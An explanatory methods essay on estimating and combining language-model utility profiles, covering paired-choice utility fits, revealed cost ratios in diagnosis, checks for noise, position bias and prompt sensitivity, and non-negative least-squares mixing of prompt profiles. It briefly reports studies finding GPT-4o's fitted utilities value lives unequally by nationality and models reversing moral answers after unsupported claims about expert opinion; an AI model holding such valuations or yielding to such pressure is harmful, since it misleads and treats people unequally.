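Five hundred events form 124,750 possible pairs, of which Mazeika and colleagues used 8,965. They started with random pairs, fitted a Thurstone model, and then concentrated on events that seemed close in utility and had appeared in few comparisons. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, so estimating each model's utilities took about 179,000 answers.

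The order of the options matters because some models choose the same letter whenever they have no clear preference. For example, when GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it always chose option A, whichever came first. When the researchers raised the sum to $10,000 or lowered it to $1,000, it chose consistently between the money and the car. Averaging over both orders turns always answering A into a 50–50 split, which counts as indifference in the fit. This averaging made the fitted utilities better at predicting choices across a wide range of models.

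They then tested whether a model's choices were coherent enough for a utility function to describe them. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted its preference in 92.0% of pairs left out of the fit, compared with 50.3% for a simulated chooser that answered at random. Larger models had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular.

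A language model's choices can be coherent even when the gaps between its estimated utilities aren't meaningful. It may always choose $1,000 over $990 and always choose $1,000 over $10, though the first difference is trivial. Both statistical models treat consistent choices as a sign of strong preference, so they can exaggerate small differences that are easy to see. In general, choices between guaranteed outcomes establish only a ranking, and the sizes of the gaps come from the assumptions about noise.

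Gambles can test the gaps between utilities. If the utilities are right, an even chance of $100 or nothing should have a utility halfway between those of $100 and nothing. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to compare such gambles with other outcomes and found that the mismatch between the gambles' measured and expected utilities shrank as models became more capable. This supports treating the numbers from the strongest models as utilities in the umbrella sense, although some mismatch remained.

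The study also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, as measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of utilities are proportional. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. The models are from 2024 or earlier, but if the trend has continued, adding another company's model to a pool may enlarge the convex hull less than one would hope.

Prompts could still change the utilities a lot. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as particular American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump.

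### Working backwards from decisions

Economists often infer people's values from their choices, an approach called revealed preference. When the outcome is uncertain, a choice depends on both beliefs and values. A doctor who orders a test may think an illness is likely, or may think it unlikely but dread missing it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher also has to measure the doctor's beliefs.

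Suppose a model decides whether to raise an alarm when the chance of danger is p. Staying silent has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. The two are equal at the threshold t, which gives

**cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = (1 − t) / t**

A model that acts once the risk passes 20% therefore treats a miss as 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 times as bad as a false alarm. With a threshold of 50%, it would treat them as equally bad.

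In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to medical diagnosis. They tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on cases of heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever and infant crying. They asked each model to estimate the probability that a patient had the condition and, separately, to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

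Real choices don't switch cleanly at a threshold, so they fitted a logit model, which makes an action less likely as its expected cost L rises:

**P(action) = e^−L(action) / (sum of e^−L over all the actions)**

For example, suppose a miss costs 4, a false alarm 1 and a deferral 0.5, and the chance of illness is 0.3. The expected cost is 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for diagnosing the illness, 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for ruling it out, and 0.5 for deferring. The formula gives these choices probabilities of about 35%, 21% and 43%. The fitting procedure selects the costs that make the model's actual decisions most likely. Only the ratios between costs are meaningful, because doubling all the costs and the amount of noise together leaves every probability unchanged.

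Costs fitted to a model's decisions predicted those decisions better than the costs the model stated when asked. Combined with the model's own probability estimates, the fitted costs implied the decision it made in 61 to 82% of cases, depending on the model. The stated costs did so in only 24 to 58% of cases. The comparison slightly favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match the same decisions, but the fit involved too few numbers for this to explain a difference of up to 58 points.

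Noise in the stated probabilities had little effect on the estimates. When the researchers added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical cost ratio changed by no more than 2.5%. A bigger problem is that some models almost always deferred in certain settings. Deferral then appears to carry almost no penalty, and few decisions remain for estimating how the model weighs a miss against a false alarm.

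### Prompts that state the costs

The same study tested whether a prompt could set a model's costs. The researchers added an instruction specifying costs for misses, false alarms and deferrals, collected new decisions and fitted the costs again. They measured progress in doublings, so if a model's cost ratio was 2 and the prompt specified 8, a move to 4 was halfway. They counted a result as approximately on target if it covered 80 to 120% of the distance, here a ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6.

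Most ratios moved in the right direction, but many stopped short or went too far. GPT-5 with high reasoning was the most likely to reach the target, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning was the most likely to stop short, and Llama was the most likely to overshoot. Ratios moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning, and this happened most often with DeepSeek.

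This could mean that the models adopted the wrong costs, or that they didn't act on any consistent set of costs. Yamin and colleagues tried to tell these apart by predicting how much each prompt would improve the decisions. Predictions that assumed the models fully adopted the requested costs had a correlation of 0.56 with the actual improvement, compared with 0.91 for predictions from the costs fitted after the prompt. So the models mostly behaved as if they had new costs, though not always the requested ones.

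Adding the true probability of illness to a prompt also made the models act as if deferring had become more costly, though the prompt contained no information about costs. A researcher who wants a profile with a particular cost ratio should therefore fit the ratio from the model's decisions and revise the prompt until the fitted ratio is close to the target. If two prompts provide different facts, a difference between their profiles may not come from the values the prompts describe.

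### Which numbers can be compared

Direct scores from different prompts share a scale, but they are comparable only to the extent that the models use that scale in the same way. Suppose one profile gives two films 0.55 and 0.45, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The average scores are 0.375 and 0.625, so the second film wins. If the researcher first rescales each profile to run from 0 to 1, the scores become 1 and 0 in the first profile and 0 and 1 in the second, and the films tie.

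The right answer depends on why the first profile's scores are so close together. Stretching the scores corrects a distortion if the model is merely avoiding the ends of the scale, but it turns a mild preference into a strong one if the prompt describes a person who hardly cares which film is on. No normalisation formula can distinguish these cases, but when there is a target, the researcher can use the fitted weights to decide.

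A non-negative combination, unlike a convex one, can make up for differences in the size of the profiles' numbers, so a large weight doesn't show that a profile is important. For example, if every profile scores three films at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, no convex combination can match a target of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, but a weight of 3 and an offset of −1 would match it exactly.

The choice of zero point can also affect the fitted weights. The market alignment condition allows an offset, but the formula Collina and colleagues fitted in their experiments has none. Omitting it is reasonable for scores from 0 to 100, where the prompt gives zero a meaning. Utilities from paired choices have no natural zero, so the fitted weights would depend on an arbitrary one. Before combining such profiles, researchers can subtract each profile's average from its utilities, and the target's average from the target's utilities,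 which has the same effect as fitting an offset.

Survey answers raise a different problem, because some questions have more options than others. In the opinion survey experiment, a person's utility is 1 for the chosen answer and 0 for the rest, and a model's utilities are its probabilities for the answers. The researchers divided all the utilities for a question with m options by √m, which divides the squared error by m, so a question doesn't count for more just because it has more options. For example, if a person chose the second of four options and a model's probabilities are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the squared differences add up to 0.22, and the scaling reduces this to 0.055, the average over the four options.

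Ratios within a profile are easier to compare between profiles. If a model treats a miss as four times as bad as a false alarm under one prompt and eight times as bad under another, the difference doesn't depend on any choice of scale. Researchers can also express utilities in a common unit such as money. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans choose between pairs of life stories that varied in income, age at death and other respects. If adding a year of life improves a story's appeal as much as adding $3,000 of annual income, the extra year is worth $3,000 of annual income. For longevity and hardship at work, the model's dollar values were within 50% of people's.

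Expressing utilities in a common unit doesn't guarantee sensible values. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from fitted utilities that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model might deny this preference if asked directly. Models may also assume different starting points. The researchers point out that a model might place little value on the news that cancer has been cured if it assumes this has already happened. Describing the starting point in the prompt would make profiles more comparable.

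### Choosing a method

Direct scoring is the practical choice for a large pool, especially when the target is itself a list of ratings. For 1,000 films, the rule for selecting pairs in Utility Engineering would require about 20,000 pairs. With 20 answers per pair and 100 prompts, that comes to 40 million calls, compared with 100,000 for direct scoring. Reading the probabilities of A and B instead of sampling would reduce the 40 million to about 4 million.

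Paired choices are worth the extra work for a shorter list, particularly if the model gives nearly every item the same score or the items have no obvious common scale, such as a kayak and a fall in global poverty. They also suit some models better than others. On one benchmark used by Wang and colleagues, GPT-4o was 90.5% accurate when it compared two replies directly and 88.0% accurate when it scored them separately, but smaller models often did better with separate scores.

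Decisions under uncertainty are the best source when the model will give advice about risks. In the drug example, a doctor needs to know how an adviser weighs a missed side effect against an unnecessary change of treatment, which a list of drug scores doesn't show. The method needs only two questions per case, but the cases must cover a wide range of probabilities, and the results show how bad some mistakes are relative to others rather than giving a utility for every item. A researcher with many treatments could score them all directly and use decisions on a smaller set of cases to check whether the gaps between the scores are the right size.

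## Checking that a profile measures a preference and not noise

A model asked for a number will almost always give one, even if it would give a different number when asked again. Two profiles can differ because of what the prompts mean, chance, or details such as which option came first. Researchers can separate these causes with a series of checks, starting with repeating the same question.

### Repeating the prompt

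Suppose three prompts each score the same film three times:

| | Scores | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt A | 40, 50, 60 | 50 |
| Prompt B | 60, 70, 80 | 70 |
| Prompt C | 50, 60, 70 | 60 |

The variance within each prompt measures noise. For prompt A, the scores differ from their mean by −10, 0 and 10. The squares of these differences add up to 200, and dividing by 2 (one less than the number of scores) gives a variance of 100. The other two prompts have the same variance.

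The three means, 50, 70 and 60, also have a variance of 100, but wording isn't responsible for all of it. Each mean comes from only three noisy scores, so the means would differ a little even if the prompts were identical. Averaging three scores divides the noise variance by three, so noise should contribute about 33. The other 67 is the estimated effect of the wording. A single score contains both the wording effect and the full noise, so the share due to wording is

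**67 / (67 + 100) = 0.40**

Averaging repeated scores raises this share. With ten scores per prompt, the noise variance of each average falls to 10, and wording accounts for 67 / 77, or 87%, of the total variance.

An estimate from one film is very rough. By a standard test, gaps this large between the three means would appear about one time in eight even if the wording had no effect. Researchers therefore need to repeat the exercise on many films, which also shows whether a prompt merely shifts every score or changes which films score highest.

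Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, made a split of this kind on a very large scale. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 qualities, such as how concrete, funny or masculine each word is. Each model gave five ratings per word and quality, about 75 million in all. The researchers described every rating as a sum:

**rating = overall average + word effect + model effect + word-by-model effect + noise**

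The word effect, on which the models agreed, accounted for 32.1% of the variance on average. The word-by-model effect, which captures how a particular model judges a particular word, accounted for 16.9%. This share ranged from 4.8% for how positive a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. The remaining half was noise and the models' general tendencies to give high or low ratings. The same formula works for a pool of prompts, with prompts in place of models, though the percentages for films could be quite different.

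Researchers can make repeats nearly identical by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, to zero, but this doesn't make the answers better. For all ten models in the same study, the average of five ratings sampled at a nonzero temperature matched human ratings more closely than a single rating at temperature zero, although the average gain in correlation was only 0.03.

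### Comparing different prompts with repeats

A pool of 100 profiles can beat a single profile just because averaging reduces noise. Researchers can measure how much the variety of prompts contributes by comparing a pool of profiles from 100 different prompts with a pool from 100 repeats of one prompt.

The film above shows why this matters. Suppose its target score is 60, and the average over all possible wordings is also 60. The expected squared errors are then:

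| What the researcher uses | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- |
| One score from one prompt | 67 + 100 = 167 |
| Average of 100 repeats of one prompt | 67 + 100/100 = 68 |
| Average of one score from each of 100 prompts | (67 + 100)/100 = 1.7 |

Repeating one prompt removes nearly all the noise but leaves that prompt's own slant. Using different prompts averages out the slants as well. About 60% of the improvement from 167 to 1.7 is available without writing a second prompt, so a comparison with a single score would give the variety of prompts too much credit. (If the average over all wordings misses the target, the last two rows keep that error too.)

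Both pools should go through the same fitting procedure and have the same number of profiles, since extra profiles also give the fit more freedom. The repeated prompt should be a strong one, such as the prompt with the lowest error on the items used for fitting. In the moral experiments of Collina and colleagues, the target is the model's own scores under the basic instruction. The repeated prompt there should be one of the rewordings, because repeats of the basic instruction would match the target almost by definition.

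The control matters less when researchers calculate expected scores from the model's probabilities. Those scores contain little sampling noise, so 100 repeats would be only slightly better than one.

### Swapping the options and reversing the question

A bias can be repeatable, so the next check is to change the layout, which for paired choices means presenting each pair in both orders. Suppose a model picks a film in 80% of trials when the film is option A and in 60% when it is option B. The estimate of the model's preference is the average, 70%, and the effect of position is half the gap, 10 percentage points.

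Direct scoring has no options to swap, but researchers can ask the opposite question. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used this idea to test 56 models on a personality questionnaire with 300 items. For each trait, some items point towards it ("I worry about things") and others point away from it ("I keep my cool"). If F is the average answer to the first kind, R the average answer to the second and m the midpoint of the scale, then

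**trait = m + (F − R)/2**

**bias = (F + R)/2 − m**

On a scale from 1 to 5, someone who answers 4 to the item about worrying and 2 to the item about keeping cool has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. If the questionnaire contained only items about worrying, the model would look anxious, and repeating the questions would give the same result.

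People who agreed more with the items pointing towards a trait agreed less with the items pointing away from it, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits. Models that agreed more with the items pointing towards a trait also agreed more with the items pointing away from it, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.81. Bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16% of the differences between people. Five of the open models gave the same number for every item. The ten proprietary models tended to be less biased, but still showed some bias.

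These figures concern differences between models on a questionnaire, and a pool of prompts for one model might do better. A researcher could easily adapt the check by asking how acceptable an act is and, in a separate call, how wrong it is. If a new prompt raises both scores, it has changed how the model uses numbers, and probably not how it judges the act. This doubles the number of calls, so it makes sense to try it on a sample of items first.

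### Rewording the question

A pool of paraphrase prompts is meant to capture some effect of wording, but changes that nobody would consider meaningful should affect the scores less than changes that are supposed to matter. If replacing "film" with "movie" changes the scores as much as replacing an action fan with a romance fan, the roles probably don't explain the differences between the profiles.

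This check is easy to get wrong. *Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) tested three small models on four moral scenarios, with three prompts per scenario for each of three schools of ethics: deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Each model answered all 36 prompts. With Gemini's help, the researchers translated the answers into logical statements about what is obligatory or permissible, then looked for contradictions between answers to the same scenario under the same school.

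The abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. That figure comes from one scenario under deontology, in which someone lies to a mother with dementia about her husband's death, and 7 of the 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across all the scenarios and ethical schools, 19 of 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Even 18% may overstate the inconsistency, because some of the prompts aren't paraphrases of each other. One describes the lie as a violation of a universal duty and asks, "Is this morally correct?" Another describes telling the truth as rigid rule-following and asks the same question, so the two prompts ask about opposite acts and argue for opposite sides. Some of the conflicts are also subtle. Llama hedged on both prompts, and the researchers counted a conflict because one answer made the lie's correctness depend on motives and consequences, while the other made it depend on a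 duty to weigh honesty against harm. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the results don't show how often it would have contradicted itself on the same prompt.

A better test would have people confirm that the rewordings mean the same thing. It would then ask the model for a score or a verdict, and compare how much its answers vary between wordings with how much they vary when the same wording is repeated.

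### Adding text that should not matter

Researchers can also add something irrelevant to a question instead of rewording it. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 30 short stories and 30 images of pleasant, neutral or unpleasant things, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. They put the stories before moral questions from three collections and measured how the answer probabilities changed. They read most of these probabilities directly and, when a question had two options, averaged over both orders, so chance and option order explain little of the result.

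When both actions broke some moral rule, adding a story changed the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When the model had to judge everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong, the average changes ranged from 6 to 48 points.

Neutral stories help separate the effect of a story's mood from the effect of adding any story. When one action was clearly right, unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of choosing it by about 30 percentage points compared with no story. But no model's probability was more than 9 points lower with unpleasant stories than with neutral ones, so most of Llama's drop came from having a story at all. Mood had a larger effect on Gemma 3 4B's judgments of everyday situations. Its probability of calling one wrong was 53 points higher after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones.

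Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect, and increased it in Gemma and Llama. Most of the models were small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1. One possible cause appeared in the written reasoning of Qwen3 4B, which treated a story about a messy roommate as a clue to the user's mood and then predicted what someone in that mood would do. The researcher wants a judgment rather than a prediction of behaviour, so prompts for moral scores should make clear which one the model is meant to give.

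Text can also be irrelevant because it gives an opinion without a reason. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 factual and 2,000 moral questions with two options each, then asked again with a note saying that experts or most people had chosen a particular option. A helpful note favored the right option after a wrong first answer, and a misleading note favored the wrong option after a right first answer. For moral questions, "right" meant the answer given by ETHICS, a collection of labeled moral scenarios. With three strengths of note and three styles of prompt, the experiment produced 972,000 answers.

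The strongest notes had these effects under the basic prompt:

| | Changed a wrong answer after a helpful note | Changed a right answer after a misleading note | Average ratio across models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual questions | 40.2% | 31.8% | 1.58 |
| Moral questions | 36.8% | 37.1% | 1.04 |

Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can partly tell good advice from bad on factual questions but not on moral ones. The moral result has a simpler explanation. Before seeing any note, the models chose the "right" moral answer only 50.3% of the time, about what they would get by guessing. Helpful and misleading notes both contradict the model's first answer. If that answer is unrelated to the label, nothing distinguishes the two kinds of note, and the ratio should be close to 1.

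An unsupported claim about what others chose reversed more than a third of the moral answers. The reversal rate after misleading notes was 10% for Llama 3.1 70B and 13% for GPT-4o, but 68% for GPT-4o mini, so researchers should test the exact model they plan to use. Telling the models not to follow outside opinion without evidence cut the average rate from 37% to 16%. Asking for one or two sentences of reasoning first raised it to 51%, which is another reason to ask for the number alone. A prompt for a profile should also not mention what experts or most people think of an item.

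### Testing whether the choices fit together

Circular choices are a sign that no utility function can describe a model's preferences. Direct scores always pass a test for circularity, even if they are random, because numbers always have an order. To test direct scores, researchers can have the model choose between pairs of the same items and count how often it picks the one with the higher score.

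Predicting choices left out of the fit is a stronger test than looking for circular preferences, but noise limits how accurate any prediction can be. If a model picks one film over another 90% of the time, the best possible forecast of a single choice is right 90% of the time. A utility function that predicts 88% of choices correctly on such pairs is therefore close to the maximum accuracy.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) ran both tests on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The models chose between outcomes in four areas. Three involved saving different numbers of people or animals, grouped by religion, country or species, and the fourth covered political policies. The models saw each pair in both orders at temperature zero. They passed the tests for circular choices, and utilities fitted with 5% of the pairs held out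 predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average. The lowest figure for any model in any area was 88.9%.

Some of this accuracy is probably due to the number of people saved, which is enough to predict many of the choices. The models almost always preferred saving more members of the same group, and DeepSeek's three favourite outcomes for religious groups all saved 1,000 people, while its three least favourite saved one. Accuracy was 98.6% for religions but 92.1% for policies, which have no such numbers. Testing on pairs that save equally many people would show how much the utilities capture beyond the preference for larger numbers. A similar test for films would use pairs with about the same average rating.

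Passing these tests rules out random answers, but it doesn't show that the model is responding to the right thing. If a model always chose the film with the longer title, its choices would never be circular and would be easy to predict.

### Comparing choices with behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They had each model write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without knowing which outcome had been promised for each entry.

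The researchers also changed the prompts in other ways, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality:

| First version | Second version | First version's wins, excluding ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome the model ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to do the best possible work | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% |
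| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% confidence interval for the first result runs from 48.7 to 53.6%, which is consistent with no effect. Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce larger differences in quality. The appeal improved the models' work, so they weren't already doing their best. Promising harmful outcomes made the work worse, which shows that the models didn't ignore the outcomes altogether.

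A utility function that predicts a model's choices very well may not describe anything that motivates it. Alternatively, training may have taught these models to do a job equally well for any acceptable cause, as a conscientious translator would. Their preferences might then still matter when the task itself is to choose. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

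The most useful behavioural check is therefore one close to the intended use. For films, a researcher could take the profile from a prompt for a romance fan, use the same prompt to ask for recommendations from the list, and check whether the model recommends the films it scored highest. An essay competition would be a weak test of those scores.

### Whether a utility function is the right description

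Even a profile that passes every check could describe values poorly. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people construct preferences from more basic reasons and values, often when they have to decide, and that preferences can change with time and context. Someone who rates a film 4 out of 5 may have weighed a moving story against clumsy acting, but the rating doesn't show either reason.

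Their second point is that some values may be incommensurable, so that no common scale measures them. A utility function assumes complete preferences, which means that for any two options, a person either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose someone can't decide whether life as a nurse or as a violinist would be better. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year for the nurse should make them prefer nursing, but for many people it wouldn't. No pair of utilities describes this, because equal utilities would make the $100 decisive and unequal ones would mean the person had a preference all along.

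When a prompt demands a number from 0 to 100, a model might score two lives at 70 because it treats them as equal, because it knows too little, or because it has no way of comparing them. We can't tell which from the scores alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to alternatives such as giving each option several numbers or a range.

The experiments with prompts test only whether a weighted sum of lists of scores comes close to another list, which requires much less than a theory of values. A critic's star ratings can help predict what someone will enjoy even if the critic never thought in terms of utility and would make no effort to see a favourite film again. Similarly, a model's scores can be useful in a weighted sum even if they don't motivate the model. A profile also describes one model under one prompt, so it doesn't have to represent what the model "really" values in every context.

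The theorems on competition also assume that providers act on their utilities. In one version, the user chooses the single AI that serves her best. In their proof, Collina and colleagues show that if she ended up much worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI, at least one provider would gain by making its AI behave like the aligned one. A provider that scored outcomes correctly but never acted on the scores would have no reason to switch.

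The reply also doesn't answer the objection to the target. If a person can't compare two outcomes, a list that gives each a number misdescribes that person, and a mix that perfectly matches the list has the same error. This is a small problem for average film ratings and a larger one for moral dilemmas. One remedy is to let people give a range instead of a single number, and count a mix as wrong only when its score falls outside the range.

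## Combining profiles and measuring the distance to a target

Researchers combine a pool of profiles into a single utility function by giving each profile a weight. They choose the weights by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between the combined function and the target.

### Fitting the weights

Put the profiles side by side in a table U, with a row for each item and a column for each profile. For the moral scenarios of Collina and colleagues, U has 1,000 rows and 100 columns. If w is the list of weights, Uw is the mix, which gives each item the weighted sum of its scores. If y is the target, the fitting problem is

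**minimise ‖Uw − y‖², with every weight in w zero or more**

where ‖Uw − y‖² is the sum of the squared gaps over all the items. Statisticians call this non-negative least squares. Requiring the weights to add up to one as well gives the best convex combination. Dividing the sum by the number of items gives the mean squared error.

As an example, take three films and three profiles:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Mean squared error |
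| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Profile A | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.037 |
| Profile B | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.037 |
| Profile C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.327 |
| Plain average of A, B and C | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.036 |
| Half A, half B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 |

Profile A misses the target by −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The squared errors add up to 0.11, so their mean is 0.037. Profile B misses by the same amounts in the opposite directions, so giving A and B weights of 0.5 each and C a weight of 0 cancels the errors. The plain average is hardly better than A alone because it gives a third of the weight to C, which ranks the films in reverse.

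When the weights add up to one, the error of a mix depends only on how the profiles' misses multiply together. Let mᵢⱼ be the average over the items of profile i's miss times profile j's miss. Then

**error of the mix = Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × mᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j**

For A and B, the error is 0.25 × 0.037 + 0.25 × 0.037 − 2 × 0.25 × 0.037 = 0. A profile with large errors can therefore be worth including if it tends to be too high where the others are too low. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) similarly defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than a wide spread of estimates. Profile C gets no weight even though it adds the most spread to this pool.

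### Why the weights can't be negative

Suppose only A and C are available. Ordinary least squares, which allows any weights, gives A a weight of 0.98 and C a weight of −0.21, with an error of 0.021. Non-negative least squares sets C's weight to zero and A's to 0.86, with an error of 0.028. The ordinary fit is closer because C ranks the films backwards, so subtracting its scores helps.

That trick is useful for prediction but not for the theory of competition. To show that competition serves the user, Collina and colleagues start from the fact that, in equilibrium, no provider would gain by switching to a perfectly aligned AI. They write this as an inequality for each provider, multiply each inequality by that provider's weight and add up the results. A negative weight would reverse the inequality, and the proof would fail.

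Non-negative weights also reduce overfitting, which is fitting chance patterns in the data that won't recur. Statisticians have long combined prediction models this way, a method called stacking. *Error Reduction from Stacked Regressions* (Chen, Klusowski and Tan, 2023) describes how Leo Breiman tested several versions in 1996. Unrestricted weights often overfitted, and non-negative weights seemed to work best. The weights added up to about one even though he didn't require it, and the combined model had a lower error than the single model that did best in cross-validation. Entrants in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, later used stacking successfully.

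Chen and colleagues proved that a version of stacking beats the best single model when each model in the pool extends the one before. Profiles from different prompts don't have that structure, so the theorem doesn't apply. They also found that forcing the weights to sum to exactly one can make the result worse, because a slightly lower total shrinks noisy predictions towards zero.

### Testing the weights on new items

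The zero error in the example with three films proves little, since three adjustable weights can match many lists of three numbers. Collina and colleagues therefore used five-fold cross-validation, fitting the weights on four fifths of the items and testing them on the rest. With 1,000 scenarios, each fit uses 800, and the final error is the average over the five held-out groups of 200.

This step matters more when there are fewer items. If part of the target is noise that no mix can predict, p unrestricted weights fitted to n items will absorb about p/n of that noise. With 100 weights and 800 items, that is one eighth, so the error on the fitted items looks about 12% too low. With only 120 items, the weights would absorb five sixths of the noise, and a useless fit could look excellent. Non-negative weights usually absorb less because many are zero.

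Researchers also want to know how the error falls as the pool grows, which depends on which profiles come first. If A and B are the first two profiles in the example, the error reaches zero with a pool of two. If A and C come first, it is still 0.037. To average out this luck, Collina and colleagues put their profiles in 100 random orders, added them one at a time and averaged the results. Doing this for all six orders of A, B and C (without holding out any films) gives:

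| Profiles in the pool | Best single profile | Plain average | Best convex combination |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.061 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.037 | 0.036 | 0 |

The best single profile also improves as the pool grows, because there are more profiles to choose from, so a fair comparison uses the same pool size for every method.

The order in which profiles are added makes no difference once all 100 are in the pool. The variation between orders therefore measures how much the result for a smaller pool depends on which profiles happen to be in it. To find out how much the final result would change with different prompts, researchers would have to write a second set of 100.

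### Why most weights are zero

With the full pool of paraphrases, the non-negative fit of Collina and colleagues used about 18 of the 100 profiles for moral scenarios and about 26 for films, counting every profile with a weight above one millionth. The convex fit used somewhat more. The formula does not explicitly favor a small number of profiles.

A weight drops to zero when the fit could improve only by subtracting that profile, as happened to C when B was missing. This is common among similar profiles. Suppose two prompts produce nearly the same scores, except that one gives comedies higher scores. An unrestricted fit could isolate the scores for comedies by adding one profile and subtracting the other. A non-negative fit can't subtract, so it often keeps one profile and drops the other.

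Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, calculated how the number of non-zero weights depends on the similarity of the columns when every pair is equally similar and only a few columns contribute to the target. If the similarity is zero, each irrelevant column has a 50% chance of getting a positive weight by accident. As the similarity rises, the number of accidental weights falls.

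With film ratings, the reason is that all the scores are zero or higher, so giving weight to another profile can only raise the mix's scores. To stay close to the target, the fit has to take weight away from other profiles. This limit on the total weight works much like the penalties statisticians add to other methods to prevent overfitting.

By Carathéodory's theorem, any non-negative combination of profiles on n items can be rewritten using at most n of those profiles. *A Fast Coordinate Descent Method for High-Dimensional Non-Negative Least Squares* (Yang and Hastie, 2024) derives this from a more general result about constrained fits. With 100 profiles and 20 items, at least one best fit gives 80 or more profiles zero weight. With 100 profiles and 800 items, the theorem may not guarantee any zero weights, so the similarity of the profiles is a better explanation for those in the experiments.

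A good prompt can get zero weight. If two profiles are almost identical, the fit may give all the weight to one of them, and holding out different items could shift it to the other. To find out whether a prompt matters, researchers can remove it, refit the weights and see how much the held-out error rises.

### A fair comparison with the best single profile

Suppose a fourth profile, D, scores the three films 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. Like the target, it has equal gaps between the films, and it ranks them in the same order. Doubling D's scores and subtracting 1.1 gives the target, so the two lists describe the same preferences, as the two sets of scores for the umbrella did. Yet D's mean squared error is 0.117, three times that of A. Even a list that gives every film 0.5, and so expresses no preference, has a lower error of 0.107.

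Mean squared error therefore reflects both differences in preferences and differences in how the profiles use the scale. A non-negative fit can correct some of the scale differences by changing the total weight, but using a single profile's original scores can't. Multiplying D's scores by 0.68 lowers its error to 0.048. Subtracting 0.3 instead lowers it to 0.027, and using the right multiplier and offset together removes it.

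A fair test lets the best single profile be adjusted in the same ways as the mix. The single profile should have a multiplier if the mix can have any total weight, and an offset if the mix has one. Researchers should rescale every profile before choosing the best one, because D would rank behind A and B on the original scores. None of this requires further calls to the model.

Collina and colleagues don't report rescaling the best single profile. Their convex fit gives some reassurance that the improvement from combining profiles isn't just rescaling, because its weights must add up to one, so it can't stretch or shrink all the scores together. For films, it reduced the error by 71% relative to the best single profile, almost as much as the 75% for the non-negative fit.

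A convex mix can still correct profiles that are too generous or too strict. Suppose one prompt scores every film 0.2 too high and another scores every film 0.2 too low. Each profile has a squared error of 0.04 and their average has none, even though both already had exactly the right preferences. Rewordings that describe a score of 100 as a "masterpiece" or a "perfect film" could easily produce such differences. Without a rescaled baseline, we can't tell how much of the reported improvement came from combining different tastes.

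Researchers should choose the best single profile on the items used for fitting, because the profile with the lowest error on the held-out items may have it by chance. The paper doesn't specify which items were used for this choice. If they were the held-out ones, the comparison slightly understates the advantage of the mix.

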